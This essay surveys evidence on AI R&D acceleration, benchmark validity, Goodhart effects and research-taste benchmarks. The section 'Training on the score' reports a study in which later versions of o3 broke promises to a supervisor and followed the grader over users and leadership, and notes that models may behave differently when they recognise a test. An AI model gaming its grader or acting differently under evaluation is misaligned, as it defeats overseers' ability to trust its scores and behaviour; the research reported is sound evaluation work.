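Some of the best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

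The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

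METR also guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Including recent internal models makes that harder to believe.

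Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of task length rises roughly linearly with index scores. If that still holds, doubling the pace at which index scores rise would halve the doubling time of task length, from four months to two. The doubling time reported in November was much longer, at 3.6 months, but it covers public models from several developers, and estimates of the longest horizons are the least reliable.

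Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both computation and better methods, so if computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. She assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour would therefore have to increase four- to ninefold. Because researchers use up the easier ideas first, she raises her estimate to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

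If faster research produces better models, which then speed up research further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends heavily on the assumption that discovery grows with the square root of labour. If discovery grew with labour to the power of 0.7, a 2.5-fold improvement would require 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3.

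In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability, including the Epoch index, has the equal units needed to call progress "twice as fast". Time horizons have this problem too, even though hours are real units, because Nguyen and Fithian's flat region shows that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Lewis's objection weakens claims about how long a task a model can finish less than claims about how much more capable it has become.

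### Research tasks at OpenAI

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers. Such tasks also dominate the time-horizon suites, because a computer has to be able to mark them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and objects to people posting the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

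OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in everyday work in October 2026, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That corresponds to a time horizon of a little under three hours, while METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's at about forty hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent success. He finds that horizons projected from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Some of the gap between the projected and internal horizons may come from the projection itself.

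Part of the gap also comes from whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If, hypothetically, a newcomer needs twelve hours for a job that someone who knows the code finishes in three, a model that can just manage the job has a twelve-hour horizon by METR's method and a three-hour horizon by OpenAI's. Familiarity would explain a factor of four in this example, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

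The rate of improvement looks less discouraging. OpenAI's success rate on these tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to twice that in October. With a slope of 1, this rise is equivalent to the horizon doubling once in seven months. With GPT-5's flatter slope, it is equivalent to the horizon doubling about every four months. Both figures assume that researchers gave the agents similar tasks throughout, although people tend to hand over harder work as a tool improves. Naam, however, finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

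Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. This doesn't fit a simple division between clear and unclear tasks, because checking a training run seems to call for judgement, while a computer can test code. If the two kinds of task were about equally long, the agents' horizon for checking runs would be more than five times their horizon for inference code, even with a slope of 1.

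METR expects this variation. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it thinks horizons across all economically valuable work range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster can therefore have the right doubling time and still be wrong by years about when AI will be able to do a particular job.

### Long tasks without long plans

A person who spends a week on a program usually has to plan, but a model with a week-long horizon may be able to finish the same work without planning. Suppose a program must pass 20 automatic tests, and each change the model tries has a one-in-four chance of fixing the next failure without breaking anything else. The model would need about 80 attempts on average, and it would never have to plan more than one step ahead. If the same job takes a programmer eight hours, the model's success counts as success on an eight-hour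 task.

METR's choice of tasks makes this less likely. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Recovering from mistakes, which Kwa and colleagues list among the causes of longer horizons, is also part of planning. A model that keeps this up for the equivalent of a week has at least some ability to plan, though the horizon doesn't measure how much of its success came from foresight rather than easy retries.

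Judgement is harder to measure in hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November suite, and that METR staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although a philosopher might read and score a short one in twenty minutes, which should make the task easy for a model with a forty-hour horizon. An experienced researcher may need only five minutes to choose between two experiments, but that choice can determine whether the next month's work is useful.

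## When a proxy stops tracking the ability

Hours are a poor unit for measuring research judgement. Psychologists face similar mismatches whenever they test something they can't observe directly, such as personality, and they developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s to deal with this problem.

### Checking an exam

Suppose Ruth's school sets a calculus exam and wants to know whether the marks reflect skill at calculus. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of validity that the school could check:

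- *Face validity*: the exam looks like a calculus test to someone who knows the subject.
- *Content validity*: the questions cover every important part of calculus. An exam without word problems would miss the skill of working out which integral to solve.
- *Ecological validity*: the exam resembles the situations in which people use calculus. An engineer has a computer and no time limit of an hour.
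- *Predictive validity*: the marks predict later performance, such as grades in first-year physics.
- *Convergent validity*: the marks agree with other measures of the same skill, such as an oral exam.
- *Discriminant validity*: the marks agree much less with measures of other skills.

Convergent validity can mislead without discriminant validity. If the marks correlate at 0.6 with an oral calculus exam but at 0.8 with a reading test, the questions on the written exam are probably so wordy that it mostly measures reading.

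*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. Discriminant validity is especially hard to show for language models because their scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together, so correlations alone can't establish that a maths benchmark measures maths.

### What 29 reviewers found

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how well benchmark designers deal with these problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. They used a small language model to screen out irrelevant papers. Then 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

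The reviewers recorded which ability each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its designers claimed about the results. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

| Feature of the benchmark paper | Share of papers |
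|---|---|
| Defines the ability | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning experts dispute. About 12 per cent of the benchmarks took all their questions from easily available sources, and another 27 per cent took some from such sources. This can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model may do well on them and still fail on larger numbers.

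The lack of statistics may be the easiest fault to fix. If two models score 80 and 84 on a benchmark of 100 questions and their errors are independent, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it may be due to chance.

Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers for the review, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review's exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

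### Picking the highest score

A valid benchmark can become invalid once people rely on it. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen.

In the mildest case, a proxy stops tracking the ability because someone picks the highest scorer. Suppose a developer trains twenty equally good versions of a model, each of which would get 70 per cent of questions right in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, their scores will differ by luck, and the best will typically be about 79. Publishing that score would overstate the model's ability by about 9 points. On a fresh set of questions, the same model would probably score around 70.

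If the versions differ in ability, the top scorer will usually be better than average, but selecting it for its score exaggerates its advantage. More extreme selection can reverse the relationship between score and ability. For example, students who write long essays tend to know more, but the longest essay among 100,000 candidates may come from someone who repeatedly copied out the question.

Bean and colleagues describe how selection can also affect a whole field. Researchers keep the methods that improve scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others. After several years, the surviving methods suit that benchmark unusually well, even if nobody has trained a model on its questions.

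### Training on the score

Choosing the best of twenty models doesn't change any of them, and in Yudkowsky's terms it supplies only log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of optimisation. Training on a score changes the model over thousands of steps, so it can produce ways of raising the score that none of the twenty models had.

Garrabrant's other two mechanisms matter most here. First, an action can raise the score without affecting the ability. If essay length is the proxy for knowledge, a teacher can raise it by making every student write two extra pages, even though the students know no more. Second, a test-taker can aim for the score itself, as a student does by learning what a particular examiner likes.

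A language model trained by reinforcement learning could learn to do the same with its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary test scores can't reveal this, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that optimizes for the grader's score behaves exactly like one that optimizes for what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then did what its documents said the grader wanted, the model was responding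 to its beliefs about the grader.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and the task then turned out to require it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
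|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. If a developer tested the late version's honesty with a grader that the model treated as rewarding honesty, it would get an excellent score, but that score would not reliably predict its behaviour under a different grader.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the models' behaviour changed much less over training, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

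To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks its results showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The results are therefore more trustworthy as comparisons between stages of training than as absolute measurements. The main evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets, the increase was small or uncertain.

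Mowshowitz (2026) describes a more informal sign of the same problem in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what a user wants, and he thinks it is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's reading of mostly negative user feedback, and it doesn't show that training on graders caused the problem. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

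### Leaked questions and unused ability

A score can also be too high simply because the model saw the questions in training, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's 100 problems without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to 20 of them from its training text. It will get those 20 right and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of about 68.

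Contamination can happen without any dishonesty, because developers train on huge amounts of text and people discuss benchmarks online. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models' scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause. The usual remedy is to use new questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version from flaws found in the previous three months.

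A score can also be too low because the testers failed to get the model to show its full ability. Doing so is called *elicitation*, and it depends on the prompt, the tools and the budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, so a model that solved the problem could lose the mark for a formatting mistake. The budget also matters, because a model that solves a problem on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89 per cent of the time. If the model can check its own answers, as a programmer can by running tests, the extra attempts make an unreliable ability fairly dependable.

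A low score shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are an extreme case because they depended heavily on the harness.

### Predicting experts' opinions

These problems are all harder with qualitative abilities. Scientists value *research taste* highly, for example, but it has no obvious unit of measurement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

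One way to measure taste is to compare a model's opinions with those of experts. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (August 2026) does this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

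Before the discussions, one expert's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They often disagreed because they expected different results from an experiment, had different views of what makes a proposal valuable, or had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one expert was highly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other experts would agree with the confident expert 77 per cent of the time.

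The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. A model whose preferences were unrelated to the experts' would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92), or 5.2 percentage points. It would score 60 per cent or more, at least 1.9 standard deviations above average, about 4 per cent of the time. But Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models, and if all nineteen had unrelated preferences, the best would reach 60 per cent about half the time.

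The evidence for Fable 5 is a little better than this suggests, because its score rose from 48 per cent at low reasoning effort to 60 per cent at maximum effort. But the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, so they contain less information than 92 independent comparisons would. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the experts is better supported, at about 2.5 times its standard error.

Some of the gap may have little to do with taste. Changing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected, but that is a difference of only about three pairs.

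A reader of *TASTE* objected that both the experts and the models had too few resources to judge the proposals. The experts spent about ten minutes on each one, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might have improved the models' judgements, the experts' or both.

Fable 5 outscored every other model that Baig and colleagues tested, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.

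### Running the experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to score taste by results instead of opinions. In TasteVal, a model or a human expert receives a problem in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on, and decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports back. This keeps programming skill out of the score as far as possible. This process repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed.

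The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If an expert's experiments need 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model's need 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This is a strong result, since the model's figure averages over several attempts while the human figure uses only the best one. But the multiplier can make a small lead look large. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, because progress slows as the easy improvements run out. A model that scores 1.00 after 20 hours is only slightly ahead at that point, but its multiplier is 2. This may help explain why two measures of the same runs show different trends. The best multiplier has doubled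 about every three months since December 2025, while models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, so the result may not apply to research where feedback takes months. They also keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the tasks represent AI research.

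### One ability or two?

Comparing how TASTE and TasteVal rank models would currently reveal very little about whether they measure the same ability, because the order on TASTE may be mostly luck. Scores on TASTE ranged from about 41 to 60 per cent, a spread of 19 points. Nineteen models whose preferences were unrelated to the experts' and to one another's would be expected to show about the same spread.

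The tests also differ in both the choice they cover and the standard they use. TASTE covers the choice of a whole project, scored against experts' opinions. TasteVal supplies the problem and covers only the choice of experiments, scored against their results. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring each of several traits by each of several methods, which would separate the two differences here.

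| | Standard is expert opinion | Standard is results |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | TASTE | Carry out the rival proposals |
| Choosing the next experiment | Ask experts to rate the plans | TasteVal |

If models did well in the right-hand column and badly in the left, their taste would be good but different from the experts'. If they did well in the bottom row and badly in the top, choosing projects and choosing experiments would look like separate abilities.

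Having experts rate experimental plans would take fairly little work, but carrying out the proposals would take a lot. TASTE's proposals were modelled on human-written ones meant to take one or two researchers four months. At that rate, one researcher would need nearly 17 years to carry out all fifty.

Researchers have tried substitutes that are easier to obtain than results. *TastyBench* tests how well models predict how quickly papers gather citations. It reports that the models did badly, but suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This standard favours conventional ideas, since an excellent proposal that nobody else pursued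 would match nothing.

### Proxies that fail in different ways

An imperfect proxy can still be useful alongside others. Suppose 80 per cent of models that have an ability pass a test, as do 20 per cent of those that lack it. If a model was equally likely to have or lack the ability before testing, one pass raises the probability that it has the ability to 80 per cent. Passing three such tests raises it to about 98 per cent if the tests' errors are independent. If all three tests are wrong about the same models, for example because one leaked document contains all their answers, the second and third passes add no information.

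The evidence on research taste partly meets this condition. TASTE depends on the opinions of ten people who often disagreed. IdeaTaste favours conventional ideas. METR found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models was useful, but this finding depends on the judgement of its own staff. None of these results would be convincing alone, but each has a different weakness. In all three, models did poorly at deciding what was worth doing without a score to guide them. TasteVal is good evidence that the best model can match experts at choosing experiments when a score comes back quickly. A laboratory could reasonably let such a model choose the next training run on a well-defined problem while people still chose the problems.

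However, TASTE, IdeaTaste and METR's finding all use human judgement as the standard, so a model with excellent but unfamiliar taste might fail all three. Carrying out even a few of the proposals that models preferred and experts rejected would help rule this out. AI agents might soon be able to do this in much less than four months per proposal by writing the code and running the experiments, as in TasteVal.
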